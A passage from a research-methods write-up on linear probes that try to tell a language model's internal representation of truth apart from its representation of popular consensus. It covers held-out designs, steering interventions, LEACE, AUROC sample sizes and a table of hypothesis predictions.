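The held-out items should differ from the training items in more than topic. Slocum and colleagues tested their adversarial probes on a topic left out of training, but all the topics were implanted with the same kind of synthetic document. Holding out a whole design is a stricter test. For example, a researcher could use surveyed trivia and calculations for development and keep the invented lakes for the final test.

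For the intervention, the researcher could ask the model whether each conflict item is true and what most people would say about it. Shifting along the truth direction should mainly change the first answer, and shifting along the consensus direction should mainly change the second. The shifts should go towards "true" for some statements and towards "false" for others, because always shifting in the same direction could merely make the model say "yes" more often.

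An intervention that has no effect is weak evidence against a probe, because a model can contain the information the probe reads without using that direction to choose its answer. In one of Jayabahu's tests, shifts along the direction that read the secret bit best moved the rate of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while shifts along a direction that read it less well moved the rate between 16% and 93%.

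Another test is to remove consensus from the activations. Ying and colleagues used LEACE, which removes the information a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. A researcher could fit LEACE to belief labels on statements balanced for truth, then retrain the truth probe on agreement items. If the original probe had mixed truth with consensus, the retrained probe should do better on conflict items.

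### How many conflict items

A common approximation, due to Hanley and McNeil, gives the standard error of an AUROC of A with n_T true and n_F false items:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_T − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n_F − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n_T · n_F)

With 50 true and 50 false conflict items, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05 and a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.80, which is clearly above chance. An AUROC of 0.60 would not be clearly above chance, because its interval of 0.49 to 0.71 would include 0.50.

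Comparing designs takes more items. If each design has 100 items and a probe scores 0.70 on one and 0.60 on another, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors. With 200 true and 200 false items in each design, the same difference would be about 2.6 standard errors.

These figures assume the items are independent. The eight statements about Istanbul and Ankara depend on the same two facts, so they provide much less information than eight unrelated statements. A researcher can allow for this by estimating the error from repeated random samples of whole groups of related statements. Lu does this, treating all the answers to a question as one group.

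### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives each kind of probe's expected AUROC, scored against the truth, on conflict items where the model has the right answer. The last column covers items on which people's guesses are evenly split.

| The probe follows | Only the public is wrong | Experts are wrong too, but evidence is available | People cannot work out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own conclusion | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
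| public opinion | near 0 | near 0 | about 0.5 |
| expert opinion | near 1 | near 0 | about 0.5 |
| a careful person's best inference | near 1 | near 1 | about 0.5 |
| truth and public opinion equally | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | near 1 |

If the model represents truth and consensus separately, each probe should predict its own label on the held-out design. If the consensus effect comes from the model's uncertainty about what is true, it should shrink as the measure of confidence improves, whereas some of it should remain if the model has a real consensus feature.

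If the model has only separate truth features for different subjects, a probe trained jointly on several designs should do well on those designs and fall to around 0.5 on the one held out. A single failure could also come from something peculiar to the held-out design, so this explanation is convincing only if the drop recurs whichever design the researcher holds out.
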